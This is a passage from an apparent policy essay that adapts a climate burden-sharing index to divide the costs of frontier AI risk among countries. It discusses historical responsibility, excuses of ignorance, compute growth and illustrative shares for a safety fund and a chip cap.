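One reply is Shue's distinction between punishment and repair, under which an innocent person can still owe repairs. Caney doubts that this distinction is enough to justify making people pay. If it is wrong to punish people for harm they couldn't have known about, it isn't obvious why it would be right to make them pay a large sum for it. Caney thinks Shue's view protects the victims but leaves out what is reasonable for the people who have to pay.

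Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, points out that an excuse removes blame but may not make the act right. The excuse of ignorance also matters less every year. A century from now, people dividing the cost of today's emissions could not use it, because today's emitters know their emissions do harm.

Strict liability would make ignorance irrelevant, but Kingston rejects it for early emissions on two grounds. American environmental law doesn't apply strict liability to common activities, and nearly everyone burned coal and oil. People also usually need notice that they will have to pay, a condition Kingston takes from Moellendorf. The first objection hardly applies to frontier AI, which only a few companies develop. The second is stronger, because no government warned developers in 2020 that their training runs would one day increase what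 their country owed. A treaty could satisfy the notice condition completely by counting only compute used after it was signed, but then nobody would be responsible for earlier training, and companies would have a reason to train as much as possible during the negotiations.

People can be at fault for their ignorance. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, reports Alexa Zellentin's argument that early industrialists had some sign that they were starting something they could not fully control, with effects they could not foresee. Baer and colleagues describe a gradual change from innocent ignorance to "active inaction", as governments heard about the danger and dismissed it. Caney suggests that people in this middle period who had reason to suspect harm should have taken precautions. It seems wrong to charge them as much as people who knew, but Caney finds no obvious way to decide how much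 less they should pay.

### Would knowing have made a difference?

Butt takes a different approach, accepting that early emitters were ignorant but asking whether they would have behaved differently if they had known. In Butt's example, a company can make a pesticide from either of two substances, X and Y, which cost the same. It learns that X makes people ill, while careful testing shows no such effect from Y. The company keeps using whichever is easier to buy. Y later turns out to be just as harmful.

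The company didn't know Y was harmful and wasn't careless in testing it, so a court could not convict it of a crime over Y. But it can't honestly claim that it would have stopped using Y if it had known, because it knew X was harmful and kept using it. Butt concludes that the company should pay for the harm from both.

The industrial powers fail this test for carbon. They were conquering and exploiting other countries during much of the period, so it is hard to believe that they would have limited their emissions out of concern for the descendants of the people living there. They also kept emitting after they learned about the danger. Butt acknowledges that governments did act on such knowledge in 1987, when they agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer soon after scientists discovered the problem.

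Caney objects that people deserve a fair chance to act correctly, and that it is unjust to treat them as if they had chosen wrongly when they never faced the choice. Butt agrees about punishment. But when there is already a burden that someone has to bear, Butt thinks a person who would have caused the harm knowingly has a weaker claim to avoid it than the victim.

Caney would still have ignorant emitters pay, but no more than they gained. He defends this by imagining that stepping on a certain patch of ground somehow hurts people on the other side of the world. Someone who steps there unknowingly seems to owe nothing if they gain nothing from it, but if they profit, they can fairly be asked to give up the profit. Gosseries applied a similar idea to emitters' descendants in *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding* (2004), arguing that they may owe compensation as free-riders even if neither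 they nor their ancestors were to blame.

### Seventy years of AI warnings

Warnings about AI are almost as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that people who build a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal that year. In 1965 I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, predicted that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people needed to make if it stayed docile enough to control.

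These three resemble Arrhenius in that their readers were mostly scientists, experts disagreed, and none of them formally warned governments. They were also reasoning about machines that nobody knew how to build. Counting responsibility from 1951 would therefore be very harsh.

By 2014 far more people had heard the argument. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three, though only 170 of the 549 people invited replied. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Demis Hassabis and many leading researchers, partly because it was mild and did not mention extinction.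 Two months later Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Sam Altman was much blunter that February. In a blog post that Miotti quotes, he described superhuman machine intelligence as probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post in March, he called on governments to regulate it. He co-founded OpenAI that December.

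The American government had considered the danger of superintelligence by October 2016, when the Obama administration published a report on the future of AI. Its experts concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. This is the closest parallel to the climate studies under President Johnson, except that Johnson's scientists took the danger they studied more seriously.

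In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, thought the fear was badly overblown. That summer Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified to the United States Senate. According to Miotti, Amodei expected that AI could help people make biological weapons within two to three years, and Bengio thought that people could lose control of AI within a few years.

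That November, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria as well as the United States and China. None of them can plausibly claim to have been unaware of the danger after that.

The first International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. About a hundred experts worked on it under Bengio as chair, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organizations. It is AI's closest equivalent in form to the IPCC's 1990 report, but its contents are much less settled. In a passage Kingston quotes, the IPCC said it was "certain" that human activity was substantially raising the concentration of greenhouse gases. The AI experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible,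 some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

### Can the founders plead ignorance?

Altman had issued a warning about AI himself, so he can't say that nobody had warned OpenAI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, named AI as the greatest risk of the century in a 2011 interview. Butt's test, which asks what people would have done if they had known of the risk, is hardly necessary in cases like these because the founders did know.

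They have two better defences. The first is that somebody less careful would have built the same thing. That may be true, but it concerns how much difference they made, not what they knew. The second is that they foresaw where the work might lead but didn't believe their own early models were dangerous. In 2016 OpenAI was training programs to play video games, and nobody saw those programs as a threat to humanity. Early carbon emitters lack this defence, because an early tonne does as much harm as a late one. The reply to the second defence is that even harmless early models spread methods and sped up the race.

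A company that never warned anybody could try to pass Butt's test by claiming that it would have stopped if it had known about the danger. The best evidence against this claim is how the company has behaved since May 2023. Miotti cites Ian Hogarth, who chaired a British government taskforce on AI, for the view that companies know their systems could be very dangerous but are unable to stop racing. The delays that Anthropic announced in 2026 show that knowing about the danger can slow a company down, but only by weeks.

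It would be fairer to use one start date for all developers than to start each company's count on the day its founder first expressed concern. Otherwise, Altman's frankness in 2015 would make him owe more relative to a competitor who had kept quiet, and future founders would learn to keep their worries to themselves. The date should be based on what a competent person in the field could have known from public sources. The beginning of 2015 is a reasonable choice, since by then the main argument was in a bestselling book and leading researchers were signing letters about safety.

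### Companies and countries

Oil companies also knew more than the public did. *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (Caney 2024) cites historians who found that Total and ExxonMobil were aware of climate change in the 1970s. In 1965 the president of the American Petroleum Institute quoted the findings of Johnson's scientists in a speech to its members. Caney argues that such companies may be liable for what they did well before 1990, and that the deaths of their former managers don't change this because the companies still exist.

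Gosseries (2024), in *Past Emissions and Distributive Climate Duties*, accepts part of this. Making a company legally liable for its past can be sensible, sometimes even for the years before 1990, because companies that expect to be held liable will behave better now. But Gosseries would not blame today's managers for their predecessors' decisions. This reservation matters less for AI, where many of the people who made the decisions in 2015 are still in charge.

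The index divides costs among countries, however, and a company's private knowledge is a poor reason to charge a whole population. Caney thinks citizens are liable for their state's policies only if they had a real and equal chance to shape them, free from manipulation and without companies dictating the result. Few Americans had any say in what OpenAI trained in 2016. If companies paid part of a safety fund directly, their responsibility could run from 2015, while their countries' responsibility could start with the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. That later date would be lenient for the United States, given what its officials wrote in 2016.

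### Do divided experts excuse anyone?

A developer might answer that the question was still unsettled in 2023, since LeCun and others disagreed. Researchers were indeed divided. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Roughly half thought the chance was lower, and many thought it was very low.

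But someone who knows that the experts are divided still knows about the risk. If half of the engineers who inspect a bridge give it at least a 10 percent chance of collapsing, an owner who keeps it open can't claim to be surprised when it collapses. The owner could have closed the bridge or paid for a better inspection. Zellentin's standard for industrialists, as Butt describes it, is similarly low, because it requires only some indication of a danger beyond their control.

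Divided opinion is a better reason to reduce responsibility for early compute than to cancel it. A treaty could count compute from 2015 to 2023 at half its value and compute from later years in full. The choice of half would be arbitrary, which is the difficulty Caney found with precaution. A discount that depended on what a company believed would reward it for believing whichever experts suited it. Applying the same discount to everyone would avoid that.

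### Why the date matters less than for carbon

Fortunately, the argument over dates makes little difference to the bills if compute is the measure. Suppose the world's annual frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year. If the latest year counts as 1, the year before it was 1/g, the year before that 1/g², and so on. All the years together add up to g / (g − 1), which gives:

latest year's share of the total = 1 − 1/g

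With fourfold growth, the latest year accounts for 75 percent of all the compute ever used. By the same reasoning, if the count includes only the last n years, the share it leaves out is:

share left out = 1 / gⁿ

A count from January 2023 to the end of 2026 covers four years. With fourfold annual growth, it leaves out 1/256 of the total, or about 0.4 percent.

Fourfold growth a year was about right for a long time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute for the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. More recent figures suggest slower growth, at least for single runs. If a typical frontier run had grown from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 to 10^26 in 2026, the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of that year's Claude models, it would have grown only 1.7-fold a year. Companies also now train more models and run more experiments, so total compute has probably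 grown faster. The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year.

The table shows how much of the total up to the end of 2026 each start date would leave out. The last column uses growth of 3 percent a year, which is roughly how fast carbon dioxide emissions rose between 2000 and 2004, according to Caney.

| Count starts in January | g = 4 | g = 2.5 | g = 1.7 | g = 1.03 (carbon) |
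|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 2023 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 12% | 89% |
| 2024 | 1.6% | 6.4% | 20% | 92% |
| 2025 | 6.3% | 16% | 35% | 94% |

The start date has little effect on the shares even if the countries doing the training changed considerably. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers did all the frontier training before 2023 and 75 percent of it afterwards. Counting from 2023 gives the United States 75 percent of the responsibility. Counting from 2014 raises this to 75.1 percent if training grows fourfold a year, 75.6 percent if it grows by a factor of 2.5, and 78 percent if it grows by a factor of 1.7. If carbon emissions had been divided in the same way but grew 3 percent a year, counting every past year would raise the American share from 75 to 97 percent.

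The choice between 2023 and 2025 matters somewhat more. Suppose China did 5 percent of the world's frontier training in 2023 and 2024 and 15 percent in 2025 and 2026. At a growth factor of 2.5, China's share is 13.6 percent if the count starts in 2023 and 15 percent if it starts in 2025. With half the weight on responsibility, the later date would add about $69 million to China's contribution to a $10 billion fund. Incomplete records created $750 million of uncertainty in the earlier example, so a Chinese negotiator would do better to argue about the records than about the date.

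Training compute is added in large, separate runs rather than growing smoothly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so a count starting in January 2023 would include the model if runs were dated by release and exclude it if they were dated by the end of training. The treaty would need to specify which date applies, but the choice matters less as later runs add to the total. Adjusting compute for better algorithms would make early runs count for even less.

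### When the date does matter

The date matters again if negotiators count something that grows more slowly than compute, such as breakthroughs. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, one of them Hinton, trained an image-recognition model called AlexNet that led much of the field to switch to neural networks. They used two gaming chips for about six days, or less than 2 × 10^18 operations, which is under one fifty-millionth of a run of 10^26. In a count of compute, Canada's share from AlexNet is effectively zero whatever the start date. But if negotiators listed 20 breakthroughs and weighted them equally, AlexNet would give Canada 5 percent of the responsibility in a count from 2012 and nothing in a count from 2014. A count from 2023 would also leave out the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which Google introduced in 2017.

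The start date also affects countries' shares of responsibility when those shares are based on a count of companies. Suppose each frontier laboratory adds one unit of responsibility to its home country for every calendar year in which it exists, on the theory that its presence alone intensifies the race. DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015, Anthropic from 2021 and DeepSeek from 2023. If only these four laboratories are counted, starting in 2010, China has 4 of the 39 units up to the end of 2026, or 10 percent. If the count starts in 2023, each laboratory has four units and China's share is 25 percent.

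Patents fall somewhere in between. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 inventions in generative AI between 2014 and 2023. Only about a quarter of them came in the final year, compared with three quarters for a quantity that grows fourfold each year, so counting from 2023 would leave out most of the total. Patents would also rank countries oddly. About 38,000 of the inventions came from China, roughly six times as many as from the United States, even though most of the companies training the best models were American. A patent is also weak evidence that its owner has made anything dangerous.

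The start date therefore matters most for the measures that reach furthest into the past, where ignorance is also the best excuse. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2012, the Toronto researchers had read no joint statement on extinction, and their model could do little more than classify images.

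## How would the burden fall on the United States, China and poorer states?

The index for AI has to use current data. Nearly all frontier compute is recent, so a country's compute today is a fair guide to its responsibility. China has grown so much richer since 2005 that incomes from that year no longer measure capacity well. The AI shares, bills and allocations below are illustrations based on public figures, and negotiators with access to company records could improve them all.

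### A threshold for 2024

The second edition's $7,500 threshold is in 2005 prices, while the income data used here are for 2024. Adjusting the threshold for nineteen years of inflation at 2.5 percent a year gives 7,500 × 1.025^19, or $11,990, which rounds to $12,000, about $33 a day. American consumer prices rose by about 60 percent over the same years, which gives the same rounded figure.

### Capacity

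The populations in the capacity formula come from the World Bank's *Population, total* (2026). Two websites that republish World Bank data supply the rest. National incomes at purchasing power parity (PPP) are from NationStat's *GDP, PPP (current international $)*, and the Gini coefficients are from Factshot's *How unequal is income within each country?*

China's average income was $27,105 and its Gini coefficient was 0.360, which gives an income spread of σ = 0.661. The natural logarithm of 12,000 / 27,105 is −0.815. Adding σ²/2 and dividing by σ gives z = −0.901, so 81.6 percent of Chinese people have incomes above the $12,000 threshold. They receive 94.1 percent of the country's income. Averaged over the whole population, that is $25,504 per person, of which $9,795 is exempt. Multiplying the remaining $15,709 by 1.409 billion people gives a capacity of $22.1 trillion.

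The table shows the same calculation for the other countries.

| | Population (millions) | Average income | Gini | People above threshold | Capacity ($ trillion) | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | $85,800 | 0.418 | 98% | 25.1 | 20.6% |
| European Union | 450 | $63,600 | varies | 99% | 23.2 | 19.1% |
| China | 1,409 | $27,100 | 0.360 | 82% | 22.1 | 18.2% |
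| Japan | 124 | $52,000 | 0.323 | 99% | 5.0 | 4.1% |
| India | 1,451 | $11,200 | 0.255 | 35% | 2.5 | 2.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 | $80,000 | 0.264 | nearly 100% | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| Nigeria | 233 | $9,100 | 0.339 | 22% | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Elsewhere | about 4,100 | – | varies | – | 42.8 | 35.2% |
| World | about 8,100 | $24,800 | – | – | 121.8 | 100% |

The European Union's capacity is the sum of its 27 members' capacities. Their Gini coefficients run from 0.238 in Slovakia to 0.395 in Bulgaria. The world's average income is from Statistics Times' *World GDP per capita* (2025), which uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures. The "Elsewhere" row applies the formula to the other countries on NationStat's list, with rough estimates for the smallest. A few, including Saudi Arabia, have no Gini coefficient on Factshot's list, so theirs are guesses. The guess makes little difference for a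 country as rich as Saudi Arabia, because nearly everyone there is above the threshold.

The World Bank's data leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan has about 23 million people and a very high average income, so including it would add roughly $2 trillion to world capacity. The American share would fall from 20.6 to about 20.3 percent.

The United States had 4.5 times China's capacity in the 2007 index, but only 1.13 times by 2024. China's national income at PPP roughly quadrupled between 2005 and 2024, from $9.1 trillion to $38.2 trillion, while its capacity grew tenfold because the share of income above the threshold, which counts as capacity, rose from about 24 percent to about 58 percent. American capacity grew only two and a half times, because most American income was already above the threshold.

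Inflation accounts for part of the growth in both countries, but not for the change in their relative positions. Our World in Data's inflation-adjusted figures show that China's economy overtook America's at PPP in the mid-2010s. Newer figures bring the two capacities closer still. The World Bank released national income data for 2025 in July (*WDI Quarterly Update*, 2026). With average incomes of $29,333 in China and $90,027 in the United States, and a threshold of $12,300, China's capacity would be about 93 percent of America's.

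Lowering the threshold by a third, to $8,000, gives China a larger capacity share than the United States, at 19.1 percent to 18.7 percent. Raising it by a third, to $16,000, gives the United States 22.4 percent and China 16.8 percent. India's share falls from 3.8 percent at the lower threshold to 1.0 percent at the higher one because many Indians have incomes between the two.

### Responsibility

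No complete public record shows how much compute each country's developers have used for frontier training. The closest published breakdown, Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, assigns almost all of it to the United States and China. It splits a multinational developer's models equally among the countries involved and leaves out any model without a compute estimate.

Chip counts provide a rough alternative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about a third of China's total, which implies that China has about 2 million, or 12 percent of the world's compute. At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, China would have about 17 percent.

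Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. This doesn't quite match the other estimate, because removing the smuggled chips from the 2 million would leave China with nearly 8 percent. A reasonable range for China's share, counted by developers' home countries, is therefore 5 to 17 percent, with 12 percent as the central figure. If developers outside the United States and China account for 2 to 6 percent, the American share is between 77 and 93 percent.

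Chip ownership is an imperfect measure of training, however. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. An estimate based on chips would also be badly wrong if Chinese developers put a much larger or smaller share of their compute into frontier training than American developers do.

More is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI's latest shares are 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a Japanese bank, gives 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and under 5 percent for the European Union. These figures draw on Epoch AI's data, so they are not an independent check.

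The next table gives central estimates as percentages of the world total, with ranges in brackets. The estimates for Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates are guesses, based on little more than reports that their shares are small.

| | By developer's home | By data-centre location |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 85 (77–93) | 72 (72–75) |
| China | 12 (5–17) | 10 (10–15) |
| European Union | 2 (1–4) | 4 (3–5) |
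| Japan | 0 (0–1) | 2 (1–3) |
| India | 0 (0–1) | 1 (0–2) |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.5 (0–1) | 2 (1–3) |
| Nigeria | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 0.5 (0–2) | 9 (5–12) |

The American share is smaller when counted by location because American companies rent and build data centres abroad. The United Arab Emirates' share is larger when counted that way, because it has few leading developers of its own but foreign companies want its energy and capital.

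### Six versions of the index

Capacity and responsibility can be combined in several ways. In the table below, "equal weights" means the plain average of the two, as in the framework's second edition. The last two columns also use equal weights and assign responsibility to the developer's home country, but they measure capacity differently.

The "AI capacity" column replaces income with each country's share of the world's AI chips by location. The "market rates" column still measures the threshold at PPP but converts income above it at market exchange rates. China's income in 2024 was about $18.7 trillion at market rates, so each dollar of its PPP income would buy about 49 cents' worth of imports. The figure is about 68 cents in the European Union, 62 cents in Japan and the United Arab Emirates, 24 cents in India and 12 cents in Nigeria.

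| Share of burden (%) | Capacity only | Equal weights, developer's home | Equal weights, location | Responsibility only, developer's home | AI capacity | Market rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 85 | 78.5 | 58.7 |
| European Union | 19.1 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| China | 18.2 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 12 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
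| India | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | under 0.1 |
| Elsewhere | 35.2 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 14.2 |

### What moves the American share

The weight given to responsibility affects the United States most. Its share of the burden rises from 20.6 percent if only income counts to 85 percent if only past compute counts. Every ten percentage points of weight shifted from capacity to responsibility adds about 6.4 points to the American share. In the 2007 climate index, shifting all of the weight added only 5.2 points.

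At equal weights, replacing income with AI chips raises the American share by almost 26 points. An American negotiator could fairly object to counting chips twice.

Using market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity (PPP) would raise the American share of capacity, taken alone, from 20.6 to 32.4 percent, because most other countries' incomes are smaller in dollars at market rates. The difference is very large for China. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses IMF forecasts, puts the American economy $11.2 trillion ahead of China's at market rates in 2026, but $11.7 trillion behind it at PPP.

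The threshold has become much less important for the United States. At equal weights, raising or lowering it by a third changes the American share by about one point, because responsibility doesn't depend on the threshold and most American income is far above it.

### What moves the Chinese share

China's share of the burden stays between 11 and 18.2 percent in every version. China has roughly similar shares of the world's capacity and frontier compute, so the choice of weights makes less difference to it than to the United States. Giving responsibility more weight still helps China, lowering its share of the burden by about 0.6 percentage points for every ten points of weight moved.

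This could reverse the usual positions in climate talks, where China has stressed that it is still a developing country. On AI, China could present itself as having a large income but comparatively little compute. Chinese diplomats would ask for more weight on responsibility and for capacity to be measured at market exchange rates, while American diplomats would ask for less weight on responsibility and for capacity to be measured at purchasing power parity (PPP).

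Replacing income with chips would lower China's share from 15.1 to 11 percent at equal weights, the largest change from any single choice in the table. American export controls are part of the reason. Using investment instead would lower China's share even more. The website *US vs China* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or about 96 and 4 percent of the two countries' total. But the website is anonymous, and these figures leave out government money, which matters a great deal in China.

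### Why Europe and Japan owe so much

If capacity and responsibility were weighted equally, the European Union would bear more than a tenth of the total burden, although its developers have done perhaps 2 percent of frontier training. About nine tenths of its share would come from its income. It has nearly as much capacity as the United States and, with 110 million more people, more people above the income threshold.

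Europe's low compute is not due to a shortage of money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, with the European Commission's plan for "AI Gigafactories". In June 2025, the data centre received its first Nvidia chips, and the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 advanced chips, while the Commission was still preparing a formal call for proposals.

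In one financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Germany ranks last among the ten countries compared because its projects take the longest. Slow planning therefore reduces Europe's responsibility for AI risk, when measured by location, without reducing its ability to pay for a safety fund. If Europe built faster, it would owe more because its responsibility would rise.

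Japan's position is similar on a smaller scale. It has 4.1 percent of the world's capacity and hardly any frontier training, so at equal weights it would owe 2 percent of the burden. Russia, another country with few frontier models, would owe slightly more than Japan because its low prices raise its income at PPP. At market rates, Russia's capacity would be about half of Japan's.

### What poorer states would owe

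The poorest countries owe almost nothing in every version. Ethiopia has 132 million people and an average income of about $3,300, and only about one in 200 has an income above $12,000. At equal weights, it would owe about $71,000 to a $10 billion fund. Malawi, with nearly 22 million people, would owe about $4,000, which might be less than the cost of collecting it.

These bills are low because the threshold removes nearly all of the countries' income from the capacity half of the index. The countries have also done no frontier training, so the responsibility half adds nothing. Even if income alone counted, Ethiopia's bill would only double. Measuring capacity by AI chips would reduce that bill to almost zero.

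India and Nigeria are no longer so poor that the income threshold exempts nearly everyone. By the formula's estimate, about 35 percent of Indians and 22 percent of Nigerians are above it. India had 0.4 percent of the world's capacity in the 2007 calculation and has about 2 percent now. If capacity and responsibility were weighted equally, India's share of the burden would be about half of Japan's, although India has nearly twelve times as many people.

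### A $10 billion fund

The next table divides a hypothetical safety fund of $10 billion a year, weighting capacity and responsibility equally and assigning responsibility by the developer's home country. The last column divides each bill by the number of people above the threshold. A government could raise the money another way, such as by charging AI companies.

| | Annual bill ($ million) | Per person above threshold |
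|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,281 | $15.80 |
| China | 1,508 | $1.30 |
| European Union | 1,054 | $2.40 |
| Japan | 204 | $1.70 |
| India | 102 | $0.20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | $5.10 |
| Nigeria | 13 | $0.25 |
| Elsewhere | 1,783 | – |

About 80 percent of the American bill comes from the index's responsibility component. If only capacity counted, the United States would pay $2.1 billion, the European Union $1.9 billion and China $1.8 billion. If the three treated the fund as joint insurance, they could split most of the cost almost equally.

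Under the framework's projected shares for 2010, the same fund would have cost the United States $3.3 billion and China about $550 million. China's bill is now larger mostly because its income has grown. The American bill is also larger, even though the American share of world income has fallen, because frontier training is much more concentrated in the United States than carbon emissions are.

The sums are small for every country in the table. India's bill would be less than a thousandth of 1 percent of its national income. Negotiators might still fight hard over the shares, because governments could use the same index for something much more expensive.

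### A cap on chips

Compute is much more expensive to give up. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so 17.1 million H100-equivalents could become about 56 million within a year. If the world would reach a round 50 million without an agreement and governments capped the total at 30 million, they would have to cut 20 million, or 40 percent, from the projected total.

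The calculation below assumes that each country's baseline is proportional to its current share of chips, counted by where the chips are located. The index shares are the same as those used for the fund.

| Million H100-equivalents | Baseline | Part of the cut | Allocation | Cut as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.0 | 10.6 | 25.4 | 29% |
| China | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 60% |
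| European Union | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 105% |
| Japan | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 41% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11% |
| India | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 41% |
| Nigeria | 0.0 | 0.03 | −0.03 | – |
| Elsewhere | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 79% |
| World | 50.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 40% |

The United States would make more than half of the total cut, but its share of the world's compute would rise from 72 to 85 percent. The ratio of US to Chinese compute would rise from about seven to nearly thirteen. These figures assume that no country pays another to make cuts on its behalf.

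A country's percentage cut depends on how its share of the index compares with its share of the baseline. The United States' share of the index is smaller than its share of the baseline, so it would cut by a smaller percentage than average. The European Union's share of the index is more than twice its share of the baseline, so it would have to switch off all its AI chips and pay other countries to give up about 100,000 more.

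The United Arab Emirates would lose only 11 percent of its compute, although foreign companies might be using most of that compute. The cut is small because the index assigns responsibility to developers' home countries, while the baseline counts chips where they are located. If the index also assigned responsibility by location, the cut would be 26 percent.

The United States would have to make an above-average cut only under the two versions of the index that depend most on compute. If capacity were measured in AI chips, it would cut 44 percent from its baseline. If only responsibility counted, it would cut 47 percent and China 48 percent, so the gap between them would barely change.

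China's allocation also depends heavily on how many chips it is assumed to have. If its baseline share were 15 percent, as MUFG's newsletter suggests, instead of 10 percent, its allocation would rise from 2.0 million to 4.5 million, provided the other baselines shrank to keep the world total the same. The Chinese government would then have an incentive to report as many chips as possible to raise its baseline, and as little past training as possible to lower its responsibility.

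Nigeria's allocation is negative because it has some capacity but almost no AI chips. At an assumed $10,000 for each unit given up, its share of the cut would cost about $257 million, twenty times its bill for the safety fund. Even Ethiopia would owe about $1.4 million, because a tiny share doesn't protect a poor country when the total is too large.

### How far to trust the figures

The United States owes the most in every version shown. It owes far more than China in all of them except the capacity-only version, where a threshold of $8,000 would put China slightly ahead. Even then, moving just 1 percent of the weight to responsibility would put the United States back in first place. It is also safe to conclude that the poorest countries owe almost nothing, but the exact sums are unreliable. Malawi's $4,000, for example, depends on the extreme upper end of its income curve, where the formula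 is least accurate.

China's capacity may not be close to America's, because the formula still counts all of gross domestic product as personal income. If households received an assumed 60 percent of national income in China and 75 percent in the United States, China's capacity would fall to $8.7 trillion, less than half of America's $17.8 trillion.

The threshold is supposed to exempt people who are still poor, and it exempts too few of them if the formula overstates their incomes. That problem remains even if the Chinese government can pay for a safety fund with money that households never receive, as a defender of the higher figure could argue.

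India's capacity is even more sensitive, because its average income is close to the threshold. Its Gini coefficient of 0.255 implies that India is more equal than Germany. The World Bank's *GINI Index for the United States* explains that the measure can describe either income or spending, and spending is usually more equal because rich people save more. With a Gini coefficient of 0.45, India's capacity would double to $4.9 trillion. If the coefficient stayed at 0.255 but households received only 60 percent of national income, India's capacity would fall to about $0.3 trillion.

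Nigeria's calculated capacity depends on which national accounts a negotiator uses. NationStat's data give an average income of about $9,070, but other World Bank figures still in circulation put it at $6,440. Using the lower income reduces Nigeria's capacity by two thirds, from $313 billion to $102 billion.

China's Gini coefficient matters much less, because so many of its people are now well above the threshold. Using the 0.449 from the 2007 calculation instead would raise China's capacity by only about 4 percent.

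The responsibility figures will also change as countries build more computing capacity. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's compute will rise to about 15 percent by 2031, with about 5 percent in Europe and 11 percent in the rest of the world outside the United States. That would leave the United States with 69 percent. If capacity and responsibility are weighted equally and incomes stay at today's levels, the US share of the burden by location would fall only from 46.3 to 44.8 percent, while China's would rise from 14.1 to 16.6 percent.

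China's share of past frontier training is currently the least certain of the important figures. If it is between 5 and 17 percent, China would bear between 11.6 and 17.6 percent of the burden when capacity and responsibility are weighted equally. For the $10 billion fund, that is a difference of $600 million a year, more than Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria would pay together.

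## Would governments accept such an index?

A government that dislikes its share can refuse to sign, so the index can serve as a treaty formula only if the countries with the largest shares agree to it. For a limit on AI, those would be the United States and China. The climate version is almost twenty years old, and no government seems to have adopted it for its own targets.

### From Nairobi to Paris

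Baer and colleagues wrote an early draft for the UN climate talks in Nairobi in November 2006, and the first full edition came out shortly before the Bali talks a year later. Governments agreed in Bali to negotiate a new deal by the end of 2009, which gave supporters of the index two years to promote it. *Právo na rozvoj v klimaticky stísněném světě* (Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2008), a Czech summary of the second edition, lists respectable backers: the Stockholm Environment Institute, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the charities Christian Aid and Oxfam, and a climate policy research programme called MISTRA.

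The clearest official support came from South Africa in March 2009. At talks in Bonn on how developed countries should divide emission cuts among themselves, the South African delegation presented several options, including a modified version of the index. Greenhouse Development Rights' *GDRs gets a strong vote of support from South Africa* (2009) records the project's delight, but also that some people found the resulting targets "challenging".

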